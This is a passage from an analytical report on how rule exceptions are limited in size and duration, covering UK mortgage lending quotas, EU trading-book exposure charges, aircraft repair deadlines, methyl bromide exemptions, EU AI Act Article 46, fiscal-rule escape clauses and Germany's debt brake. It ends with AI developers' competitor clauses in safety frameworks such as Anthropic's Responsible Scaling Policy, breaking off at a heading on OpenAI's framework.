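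According to *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios*, a page from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates some of the lenders, the PRA will now publish the market's share every quarter. It will also publish the proportion of all completed mortgages that the policy covers. Small lenders are exempt, and the PRA records a recommendation to raise the main threshold for that exemption from £100 million to £150 million of mortgages a year. The coverage figure lets outsiders see roughly how much lending the quota leaves out.

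Even a well-monitored quota depends on how it defines the loans it counts. The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold* reports that the FPC is considering a new threshold of five times income. A person earning £40,000 could then borrow £199,000 without using a place in the quota. UK Finance, which lobbies for the banks, estimates that the change would free up capacity equal to 7 percent of new mortgages. For a lender with an average share, that would be another 700 loans out of 10,000, although the quota would still be 15 percent.

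### A charge for oversized trading positions

European banks may normally expose no more than 25 percent of their core capital, known as Tier 1, to a single client or connected group. Article 395 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation lets a bank exceed that cap in its trading book, which holds the securities and derivatives it buys to trade or to hedge other trades. The bank must then meet an extra capital requirement and report the excess and the client's name to its supervisor.

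The price rises with the size and age of the excess. Under Article 397, the calculation starts from the ordinary capital charge for the risk that something goes wrong with that particular client. For the first ten days, the bank must meet an extra requirement of twice that charge on the excess. After that, larger excesses cost more:

| Part of the excess, as a share of Tier 1 capital | Multiple of the ordinary charge after ten days |
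|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 2 |
| 40% to 60% | 3 |
| 60% to 80% | 4 |
| 80% to 100% | 5 |
| 100% to 250% | 6 |
| Above 250% | 9 |

A bank with €10 billion of Tier 1 capital and a €10 billion trading position in one company's shares exceeds its €2.5 billion limit by €7.5 billion, or 75 percent of Tier 1 capital. If the ordinary charge is 8 percent, the extra requirement for the first ten days is €1.2 billion, twice the ordinary charge on the excess.

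On day eleven, the bank has to divide the excess into bands. The first €4 billion requires €640 million of capital, the next €2 billion requires €480 million and the last €1.5 billion requires another €480 million, which brings the total to €1.6 billion. If capital costs the bank 10 percent a year, keeping the excess costs it about €440,000 a day, so it has a reason to sell unless it expects the position to earn more. The charge works like the penalty in Lohmann's model.

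But the charge bears little relation to the loss the cap is meant to prevent. If the company's shares became worthless, the bank would lose €10 billion, all of its Tier 1 capital. If the investment looked safer and had an ordinary charge of 1.6 percent, the extra requirement after ten days would be only €320 million, though a complete default would cause the same loss. The charge also doesn't account for losses outside the bank. Pozdyshev and colleagues point out that large exposures can threaten the financial system when several banks have similar ones. A charge that depends only on one bank's excess does not reflect what the others hold.

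The rule therefore also needs a maximum size, but the EU's is extremely high. The bank's trading exposure to one client may reach 500 percent of its Tier 1 capital during the first ten days of an excess. Excesses that have lasted longer may together reach 600 percent. The bank in the example could thus have a €50 billion exposure to one company, and if that exposure lost a fifth of its value, the loss would equal all the bank's Tier 1 capital. If the exposure were in shares, the extra capital requirement of €7.6 billion would probably stop the bank from reaching that size. At an ordinary charge of 1.6 percent, the requirement would be about €1.5 billion, which the bank might be able to meet.

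#### Britain lowers the ceiling

The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU, but the PRA is now replacing it. Wraight (2026) reports in *PRA scraps trading book excess allowance and caps third-party exposures at 85%* that from January 1, 2028, these exposures may not exceed 85 percent of Tier 1 capital. The PRA had argued that the extra capital under the old rule was "likely to be small compared to the size of the maximum loss allowed."

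Under the new rule, banks still face a capital charge because they must apply a 100 percent risk weight to the part of the exposure above the limit. At the usual minimum of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, a bank with 10 billion of Tier 1 capital and the largest exposure allowed, 8.5 billion, would need about 480 million of capital for that part. In the earlier example with shares, the old table would have required about 1.1 billion for the same position after ten days. The charge may therefore fall for some positions, but the largest possible exposure also falls, from 50 billion to 8.5 billion. Even the new ceiling is far from cautious, because a bank could survive losing the whole 8.5 billion only if it had taken few other losses.

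The PRA expected the change to have a limited impact, which suggests that few banks were using much of the old allowance. That was a reason to lower the ceiling, because a lower one would affect banks little in ordinary years and prevent a catastrophe if one of them became reckless. Low use would have been a poor reason to keep the old ceiling, because an exception can go unused for a long time and then be used, as presidential exemptions from the Clean Air Act were.

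A rule that depends on the age of an excess also gives banks a reason to restart the count of days. A bank could sell a position on the ninth day and buy it back on the tenth, or move it to another company in the same group. Wraight reports that the PRA amended its rules to stop banks from avoiding the ten-day restriction through transfers or artificial transactions. Supervisors still have to tell artificial sales from real ones, which is much harder than counting days.

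### Repair deadlines on aircraft

Aviation regulators give more weight to what is wrong when deciding how long an exception may last. In principle, everything installed on an airliner must work before it takes off, but some equipment has backups or matters only in certain conditions. Airlines therefore keep a minimum equipment list, which specifies the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. For example, an airline may have to keep an aircraft away from icy conditions while its ice protection is faulty.

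Each list comes from a master list for that type of aircraft, which the regulator approves. An airline can make its own list stricter but not looser. In both Europe and the United States, regulators give each listed item one of four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair, after the day of discovery |
|---|---|
| A | Specific to the item |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
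| D | 120 calendar days |

If a mechanic finds a category C fault on March 1, the airline has until the end of March 11 to repair it. European rules let the regulator approve a procedure for extending a B, C or D deadline once, by no more than the original interval. The latest new deadline here would be March 21. The airline may use an extension only if events beyond its control, such as a missing spare part, prevented the repair. It must notify the regulator and plan the repair for the earliest opportunity.

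The airline can extend the deadline only once and must measure the extension from the original interval, so it cannot accumulate small delays as in the ratchet described earlier. The longest possible periods are 6, 20 and 240 days.

The list also separates the judgment about safety from the pressure to depart, because engineers and regulators decide how dangerous a fault is when they write the master list, long before the fault delays a flight. The captain can still refuse to fly the aircraft. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy decided on each waiver with the next launch approaching.

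A list organized by item can miss how faults interact or what causes them. In August 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that a temperature probe on a Spanair MD-82 was overheating on the ground. The airline's list allowed the aircraft to fly without the probe's heater if the crew didn't expect ice, so the mechanics disconnected the heater. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speeds, and no alarm warned them. The crash killed 154 people. Spanish investigators could not establish why the alarm had failed, but found that a faulty relay could have caused both the overheating and the alarm failure.

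The aircraft crashed on its next takeoff, so the deadline made no difference. A time limit reduces the total risk from a known fault by reducing the number of flights made with it, but it doesn't make any one of those flights safer. It may also give false comfort if the engineers have misdiagnosed the fault.

An airline could also make a superficial repair, let the fault return and start a new interval, like a bank that sells a position just before its excess becomes more expensive. To prevent this, someone has to look for repeated faults on the same aircraft instead of checking each deadline separately.

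### Methyl bromide and the yearly application

Repair deadlines work well when somebody already knows how to fix the problem. But farmers who fumigated soil with methyl bromide before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes often had no ready replacement. Because the gas damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required developed countries to end its ordinary production and consumption by 2005.

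The treaty allowed continued production for "critical" uses, and in 1997 its member countries agreed on the criteria. A government had to determine that going without methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption, and that the users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. To justify new production, it also had to show that users were minimizing their use and emissions, that existing stocks could not supply them, and that the government was making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives.

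"Significant market disruption" is open to argument, and growers had an obvious interest in finding alternatives unaffordable. But their government had to nominate each use and quantity, a technical committee reviewed the nomination, and the member countries then decided. Because applicants were required to develop alternatives, they also had to show progress toward no longer needing the exemption.

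The United States was the largest user of these exemptions. In 1991, the treaty's baseline year, it had consumed 25,528 tonnes. The exemptions then fell as follows:

| Year | US critical uses authorized (tonnes) | Share of the 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37.4% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26.4% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 16.7% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8.1% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

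Looking only at 2005, the first year of the ban, one could reasonably have concluded that the exemptions had undone the ban. In the previous two years, the treaty had limited each developed country to 30 percent of its baseline, which was about 7,660 tonnes for the United States. The exemptions for 2005 authorized more use than that limit had allowed. The member countries capped new US production for 2005 at 30 percent of the baseline, so the rest had to come from stocks.

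Over the next eleven years, however, the authorized amount fell by nearly 98 percent, or about 29 percent a year. The United States requested no exemptions for 2017. No schedule in the treaty required this decline. An exemption expired unless the member countries renewed it, so growers had to justify their remaining uses again as alternatives improved. If exemptions had instead continued until revoked, the countries that wanted to end them would have had to make the case.

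It is hard to know how much of the decline came from this procedure, since growers might have adopted good alternatives anyway. The same treaty lets countries use methyl bromide without limit, and without applying each year, to fumigate goods for quarantine and before shipment. Worldwide use for these purposes stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year long after 2005, while the uses that needed yearly approval almost disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because importing countries often require fumigation and alternatives must meet strict standards, so one would expect a slower decline in these uses.

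The criteria were also difficult to enforce. NRDC sued the EPA for allowing new production of methyl bromide when companies still had large stocks. In 2006, a US appeals court ruled that the member countries' later decisions about critical uses were not law that American courts could enforce. The United States could therefore have exceeded the amounts allowed by those decisions and no domestic court would have stopped it, although other countries would have seen the figures and could have objected. The decline continued after the ruling, so the weak enforcement did less damage than it might have.

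If the countries had agreed in advance to a fixed schedule, cutting each exemption by 29 percent a year, growers and chemical companies could have planned with more certainty, but the countries would have had to guess how quickly alternatives would arrive. A yearly review lets countries respond to new evidence, but it also lets applicants lobby every year for a slower decline. Countries could combine the two approaches by setting a declining maximum and requiring applicants to justify any amount below it.

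### High-risk AI before its assessment is complete

The EU's AI Act has an exception that lasts while someone completes a specific task. Before selling or using a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps the police assess evidence, its provider must complete a conformity assessment. This checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

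Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, authorize a specific high-risk AI system before its conformity assessment is complete. It may do so for exceptional reasons of public security, or to protect people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The provider must justify the request and finish the assessment without undue delay. The authorization applies only in the authority's own country.

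The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. This makes the exception much narrower than the presidential exemptions from the Clean Air Act, which release a factory from the emission standard itself. During an epidemic, for instance, Article 46 could let a hospital start using a system for prioritizing emergency patients before the paperwork was finished, but not if the authority believed the system was unsafe. However, the authority has to judge whether the system complies before the usual evidence is complete. It could test the system itself, if it had the time and staff, or rely on the provider's assurances.

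After granting an authorization, the authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If none does, the authorization counts as justified under the Act. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the authorization is unlawful or the finding of compliance is unfounded, the Commission consults the country and companies involved and then decides whether the authorization is justified. If the Commission finds that it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it.

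This gives outsiders a chance to catch a bad exception, but the default favors the applicant. Fifteen days is a short time to understand an unfamiliar system, and Article 46 doesn't require anyone to stop using it during the review. The notice may also omit sensitive operational information about law enforcement, which another country might need in order to object.

#### Permission after the fact

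Police and civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk system without authorization in an urgent situation, if there are exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorization without undue delay, during or after the use. If authorization is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

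Requiring the police to discard the results gives them a reason to use this route only when they expect approval. But the rule is less effective if they have already acted on the results, because deleting a list of suspects that the system produced does not undo a search or an arrest based on it.

#### A limit without a number of days

Under Article 46, an authorization must last for "a limited period", but there is no maximum. When it ends depends on the conformity assessment, and the provider controls much of the pace. A provider that already has permission to sell its system has less reason to hurry. The assessment must be completed "without undue delay", so the authority has grounds to complain if it is slow, but a provider can usually find a reason why testing or documentation is taking longer than planned.

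Drawing on the aviation rules, an authority could set an end date when it grants the authorization, allow one extension no longer than the initial period, and require evidence that something outside the provider's control caused the delay. If the initial period were 60 days, no provider could use the exception for more than 120. Authorities can already set an end date under Article 46, but the Act doesn't require one, so the length of the exception may differ from country to country.

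There is no record yet of how authorities use this power. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 delayed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery apply from August 2, 2028, and many of these products follow exception procedures in other EU laws instead of Article 46.

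## Getting back under the limit: evidence from fiscal rules

Nobody knows yet how long exceptions under Article 46 will last, but governments have many times suspended fiscal rules, which limit their own borrowing, and economists have measured how quickly governments got back under the limits. A deficit rule caps what a government may borrow in a year, and a debt rule caps the total it owes, usually as a share of national output (GDP). The European Union's limits are 3 percent of GDP for deficits and 60 percent for debt.

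A deficit limit and a debt limit have to be consistent with each other. If a government runs a deficit of b percent of GDP every year and nominal GDP grows at a rate θ, its debt eventually settles at b(1 + θ)/θ percent of GDP. Jonung and Debrun (2020), in *Under Threat*, point out that a 3 percent deficit is consistent with debt of about 60 percent only if growth is about 5 percent a year. At 3 percent growth, the formula gives debt of 103 percent of GDP. A government could then obey the deficit rule every year and still break the debt rule, and no escape clause would fix that inconsistency.

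### What an escape clause should contain

In 2020, as governments suspended their fiscal rules to fight the pandemic, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published advice on how to do so in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, by Gbohoui and Medas. The paper recommends that an escape clause list the few events that can trigger it, name who may activate it, set a timetable and procedure for returning to the rule, and provide for monitoring and public explanation. The trigger should be outside the government's control and, if possible, defined numerically. Parliament should approve the suspension, and an independent fiscal council of budget experts can check whether the trigger has occurred.

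Countries differ a lot in how they return to a fiscal rule after using an exception. Panama's clause gave the government three years to return to the rule and did not require it to offset the extra borrowing. Switzerland records deficits from emergency spending in a separate account, and the government must run surpluses to bring that account back to zero over six years. If both countries borrowed an extra 6 percent of GDP, Panama could keep the extra debt, while Switzerland would need surpluses averaging 1 percent of GDP a year for six years. The Swiss method reverses the effect of the exception, but it could force spending cuts during a weak recovery.

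A government may also avoid its own escape clause. Panama's clause allowed an extra deficit of 2 percent of GDP in 2020, so the National Assembly passed a new law allowing more. Peru suspended its rule by decree instead of using its clause, which would have set conditions for returning to the limit. The pandemic may have justified larger deficits than governments had planned for, but Panama still had an active escape clause in 2024, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an IMF survey by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025).

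### How long the exceptions lasted

By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule. More than two-thirds of the rules had escape clauses, over twice the share in 2000. Few rules had them during the 2008 financial crisis, when several countries set their rules aside. In the pandemic, nearly 40 percent of economies with rules activated an escape clause, according to an article published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

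Alonso and colleagues count fewer than two active clauses in an average year of the 2010s, and 52 in 2020. There were still 36 in 2023, although clauses with a time limit allow 1.7 years on average. The number fell to 10 in 2024, probably mostly because the EU's general escape clause, which covered all 27 member states, ended after 2023. The EU had activated it in 2020 without an end date and extended it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

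The missing end date was typical. In another IMF study, *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) find that many clauses specify what triggers a suspension but not how long it may last. Governments often extended suspensions by three to four years, even after the shock had passed.

Ending a suspension does not bring the deficit down. In 2024, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging and developing ones were still over their deficit limits, by a median of 2.0 to 2.5 percent of GDP. In most countries debt was above its ceiling, by an average of 25 percent of GDP. Escape clauses do not fully explain these breaches, because about 20 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits between 2009 and 2019, when almost no country was using a clause.

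Alonso and colleagues also estimate how fast an excess shrinks. For a country above its deficit limit, about 58 percent of one year's excess remains in the next. A typical excess of 1.9 percent of GDP would therefore fall to about 0.2 percent after four years. For debt, 87 percent remains each year, so a quarter of the excess is still there after ten years. These estimates may overstate how fast countries get back under the limit, because they describe a return to each country's own average, which may itself be above the limit.

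The survey scores each country's fiscal rules on their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility. In advanced economies, countries with higher scores tend to exceed their deficit limits by less. In emerging and developing economies, the relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance. Governments that are careful with their budgets may also write better rules, so the result for advanced economies doesn't prove that the rules' design reduced the excess.

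### Automatic corrections and borrowing costs

A correction mechanism is the part of a fiscal rule that specifies what a government must do after it breaks the limit or stops using an escape clause. About 40 percent of countries with rules had one in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2000, but many require only a report or a plan. Acalin and colleagues report that Slovakia's, by contrast, freezes public sector wages when debt passes 53 percent of GDP and requires further spending cuts above 55 percent.

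In *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads*, Acalin, Martinez and Roch (2025) found only six countries with rules of this kind: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. They asked whether adopting such a rule lowered a country's spread, the extra interest its government pays compared with a very safe borrower such as the United States or Germany.

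Their main method is synthetic control. For each country, they built a stand-in from a weighted mix of other countries whose combined spread had closely followed that country's own in the six months before parliament approved the rule. Costa Rica's stand-in was 84 percent Tunisia, 10 percent China and 6 percent Albania. If Costa Rica's spread fell further than the stand-in's after the approval, they attributed the difference to the rule.

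The median spread was about 10 percent lower than the stand-in's after six months and about 25 percent lower after a year. For a country that had been paying 3 percentage points over the safe rate, the 25 percent reduction would save 0.75 points. If it refinanced debt worth 10 percent of GDP each year, it would save 0.075 percent of GDP in the first year, and more as it replaced older loans.

To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers pretended that each comparison country had adopted a rule on the same date. Over most of the following year, fewer than 1 percent of these imaginary sets of reforms produced an average fall as large as the real one. A separate analysis of 89 countries found that rules with these mechanisms lowered spreads more than other fiscal rules did, by 12 to 20 percent.

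The results for individual countries are weaker. At the latest date the study reports for each country, only Cyprus's fall is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Armenia's fall has a 22 percent probability of arising by chance, and Slovakia's 26 percent. Poland had only 12 comparison cases, so one with a larger fall is enough to put Poland's probability at 8 percent.

The estimate for Cyprus has a different problem, because the country's stand-in consists entirely of Belarus. Any setback in Belarus that year would have made the Cypriot rule look more effective. When the researchers removed the most heavily weighted country from each stand-in, the median effect shrank from 25 percent to about 10 percent. They note that the remaining countries were a poorer match, so the smaller figure is also uncertain.

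It is also hard to know whether the mechanism caused the fall. A government that agrees to an automatic freeze on public wages has probably already decided to control its debt, and lenders may be responding to that decision. Cyprus's spread was falling before parliament approved the rule. Costa Rica's fell again after the pandemic, but by then the country also had IMF loan programs. The study is reasonable evidence that lenders value a definite promise to cut borrowing, but it doesn't measure whether the six governments kept that promise.

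### Planned exceptions and improvised ones

Lenders also seem to distinguish a legal exception from a simple breach. *Fiscal rules, escape clauses, and credit markets* (Aguilera-Torres, Talbot Wright Siraqyan and Villena, 2025) examined 56 countries from 1985 to 2015. During financial crises, escape clauses were associated with lower government borrowing costs and a smaller fall in bank lending, while governments that departed from their rules without a clause saw no such benefit. *Flexible Boundaries* (Ulloa-Suárez, Valencia and Guerra, 2025) used synthetic controls to study the effects of activating a clause. According to Acalin and colleagues, it found that both debt and spreads fell.

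An exception clause that suspends a debt limit may lower debt by reassuring lenders that the extra borrowing is temporary, which keeps interest costs down. Another possible explanation for the lower debt is that countries with well-written laws also tend to have better budget offices, and would have come through the crisis in better shape anyway.

A strict path back under the limit can do harm if it begins when spreads are already high. Andrian, Rodriguez and Valencia (2026), in *The Cost of Credibility*, studied about 100 countries that cut their deficits between 1990 and 2022. They estimated that cuts made when spreads were already high had a recession cost of 7.9 percentage points under strict fiscal rules and 2.0 points under flexible ones. A return path needs dates, but it may also need to let the government cut more slowly while the economy is shrinking. Finland and Spain allow one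 and a half to two years for corrections, and Grenada sometimes allows three.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the business cycle) to 0.35 percent of GDP. The government may exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond its control and seriously harms public finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve the extra borrowing and adopt a plan to repay it within a reasonable time.

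The Bundestag used the clause in 2020, 2021 and 2022. It first planned to start repaying the 2020 loans in 2023 and finish within twenty years, but later moved the start to 2028 and the end to 2058. The constitution required a repayment plan but set no dates, so the Bundestag could postpone the repayments without breaking the rule.

By the end of 2021, the government had not used €60 billion of the borrowing parliament had approved for the pandemic. A new coalition moved this borrowing permission into a climate fund so it could borrow and spend the money in later years, when the debt brake would apply again. It argued that the pandemic had held back investment and that the fund would help the economy recover. Parliament passed the change in early 2022 as an amendment to the 2021 budget.

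Opposition members of parliament challenged the transfer, and on November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void. The court accepted that parliament has some freedom in how it responds to an emergency. But it found that the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending would address the pandemic. The government had also used one year's emergency to justify borrowing in other years, and had amended the 2021 budget after 2021 was over. The court added that parliament must explain the link more carefully the longer ago the emergency began.

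As with the Michigan coal plant, a vaguely worded emergency clause restrained the government because a court could enforce it. The court also prevented the government from declaring an emergency in one year and using the exception whenever it liked.

The ruling took €60 billion from the climate fund and put other off-budget borrowing in doubt. In December 2023 parliament declared an emergency for that year, so that loans already taken out would be legal. The coalition collapsed in November 2024, after the finance minister refused to agree to another suspension to pay for aid to Ukraine.

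In March 2025, after an election but before the new parliament met, Germany's outgoing parliament amended the constitution by the required two-thirds majority. Defense and certain other security spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts toward the debt brake. A separate fund may borrow €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate projects. The states, which previously had to balance their budgets, may now together borrow up to 0.35 percent of GDP a year.

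These changes raise the effective limit. If Germany spends 3.5 percent of GDP on defense, 2.5 percent is outside the limit. The fund adds an average of about €42 billion a year, or nearly 1 percent of GDP. With these exemptions and the original 0.35 percent, the federal government could run a structural deficit of about 3.8 percent of GDP, around eleven times the figure still in the constitution.

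There was a good case for changing the rule. Germany's debt was low for a large economy, and rearmament will take many years, so yearly emergency declarations would have been a poor way to fund it. Parliament also made the change openly, with a larger majority than the emergency clause requires. But of the two main exceptions, the infrastructure fund has a maximum size and an end date, while the defense exemption has neither, so governments will have an incentive to describe spending as defense for as long as the exemption lasts.

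### The EU's escape clause for defense

Germany was also subject to the EU's limits. Since a 2024 reform, each EU country has agreed a spending path that lasts four or seven years. A national escape clause lets a single country depart from its path when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances, provided the departure does not endanger those finances in the medium term. The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, decides on each request after a recommendation from the European Commission, and it must set a time limit for the departure.

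In March 2025 the Commission invited countries to use this clause for defense. From 2025 to 2028, a country using it may exceed its path by as much as its defense spending has risen since 2021, measured as a share of GDP. The excess is capped at 1.5 percent of GDP a year. A country that used the whole allowance for four years would borrow about 6 percent of GDP more than planned, before interest.

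In July 2025 the Council approved the clause for fifteen countries: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Germany followed in October. France, Italy and Spain, the next three largest economies, were not in the first group. Permission to borrow was less useful to them because their high existing debt makes extra debt more expensive.

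This clause is much better bounded than Germany's own defense exemption. It caps the excess, sets a final year, and measures the excess from the agreed path, so a country cannot add a new allowance to the old one each year. The link to defense also constrains countries somewhat. In November 2025 the Commission concluded that higher defense spending explained why Germany's deficit was above 3 percent but did not fully explain Finland's, so it proposed a formal correction procedure only for Finland.

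Having the Council approve the exception is a weakness. Sixteen of its 27 governments had asked for the same exception, so few of them had a reason to question another's request. The Council can also extend the period by up to a year at a time if the exceptional circumstances continue, and Russia's threat to Europe could easily last beyond 2028.

The clause is least definite about how a country returns to its spending path. The country does not have to repay the extra debt, but after 2028 it is supposed to fit the higher defense spending into its ordinary budget by cutting other programs or raising taxes. A country 1.5 percent of GDP above its path would have to find that amount, though its next spending plan can start from the higher level and spread the adjustment over several years. Soldiers' pay and the maintenance of new equipment continue after the clause ends, so it would have been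 safer to require each country to say in advance how it would pay for them.

### The case against strict enforcement

Jonung and Debrun think reforms of this kind often make fiscal rules worse. A good rule, they write, should be simple, flexible and enforceable, but can have only two of these qualities at once. A simple, enforceable rule, such as a ban on all deficits, is too rigid in a recession. If drafters add exceptions and still want strict enforcement, they have to define every exception and close every loophole, until hardly anyone understands the rule. The EU revised its rules this way several times. Gordo, in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules*, agrees that they became so complex that nobody could really enforce them.

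They also argue that full compliance is the wrong goal. In their model, a government whose debt d exceeds the best level d* suffers a loss of ψ(d − d*), where ψ measures how strictly the rule is enforced. If the rule were perfect, a suitable ψ would keep debt exactly at d*. But if obeying the rule sometimes does harm, for example by forcing cuts in useful investment, the best ψ is smaller and some excess debt is better than none. Halac and Yared's model also allows for breaches in years of extreme need.

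A rule can also restrain a government that breaks it. Suppose a government would run a deficit of 6 percent of GDP with no rule, but keeps to 4 percent because it does not want to be too far above a 3 percent limit. Compliance tables will record a failure, although the rule has reduced borrowing by a third. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found a similar effect in a 2021 study of the EU's 3 percent limit, which drew deficits toward 3 percent from both sides. Large deficits became less common, but so did large surpluses, so some careful governments may have treated the limit as a target.

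Jonung and Debrun propose replacing enforcement with public criticism. A simple formula would show what budget balance a government should aim for, much as the Taylor rule helps economists judge central banks' interest rates. A government that ignored the formula would face no formal penalty, but an independent fiscal council would loudly criticize it. They present this as an option for countries where strict rules have failed, and admit that enforcement has its uses. For example, when the EU opens a formal procedure against a country for an excessive deficit, lenders tend to charge that country more to borrow.

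Germany's experience supports part of their argument. Parliament rewrote the debt brake sixteen months after a court strictly enforced it. But the emergency clause the court enforced is only a few sentences long, so strict enforcement does not always need the elaborate detail they criticize. Slovakia's debt thresholds are also easy to understand. Giving an exception a maximum size and an end date adds very little complexity and makes it easier for a fiscal council to tell the public that a government has gone too far.

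Their proposal also depends on critics that many countries lack. Fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a fiscal council, and Alonso and colleagues found that only about a third of the councils in emerging and developing economies had published a communication strategy. Where voters don't trust the government or follow the budget, public criticism may put very little pressure on a finance minister.

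## Clauses that let AI developers lower safeguards when a competitor does

Several AI developers have given themselves room to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. This condition is much harder to check than a government's deficit, which anyone can look up. The developer making the comparison often knows little about its competitor's safeguards, and it can save time and money by concluding that they are weak.

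These competitor clauses depend on marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk that would exist without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this a sensible measure in general because absolute risk is so hard to estimate. The result depends on the baseline, which could be human experts, AI models from an earlier year or the developer's own previous model. The brief questions using a competitor's current model instead. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this comparison with competitors, some only implicitly.

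### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy's exception for competitors covered only an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless AI development would soon cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it, in a case where AI could help stop it. Anthropic promised to loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, which is a weaker condition than getting their approval, but few situations would have qualified for the exception.

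Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but its exception was much wider than the 2023 version's. The 2023 clause was for a case where Anthropic's AI might help stop a reckless developer. The 2024 clause dropped that condition and applied if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate, instead of consulting governments first.

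In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge to pause with commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments are now in an appendix to the policy, whose version 3.4 took effect in July. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

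| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What version 3.4 promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until Anthropic can make a strong argument for safety, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
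| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", but delaying shrinks the lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead, treats anything over two months as significant and needs ten months to build the safeguards. If its competitors keep working at the same pace, the promise expires after two months, with eight months of safety work left. The commitment limits how long Anthropic must hold back, rather than how long it may take the extra risk, as a bounded exception would.

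The second promise depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless company can cancel it. If there are four such competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it has only a 41 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence about all four. The policy requires clear or strong evidence before either duty to delay arises, so neither duty stops Anthropic from going ahead when the evidence is uncertain.

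Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In the appendix, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

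#### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Strict consequences work badly when the company that would face them also measures whether the threshold has been reached.

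*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change inside Anthropic, says that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post accepts that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post at LessWrong, another forum, replied that Anthropic could have said directly if its policy was conditional on other companies' behavior, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

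The 2024 clause supports the post's claim that there was already a way out, but the commenter is right about the size of the change. To use the 2024 clause, Anthropic would have had to lower a safeguard its own policy required. Under version 3.4, it can go ahead alongside a careless competitor without making an exception, although it must explain its reasoning in a published report if it relies on marginal risk.

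### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

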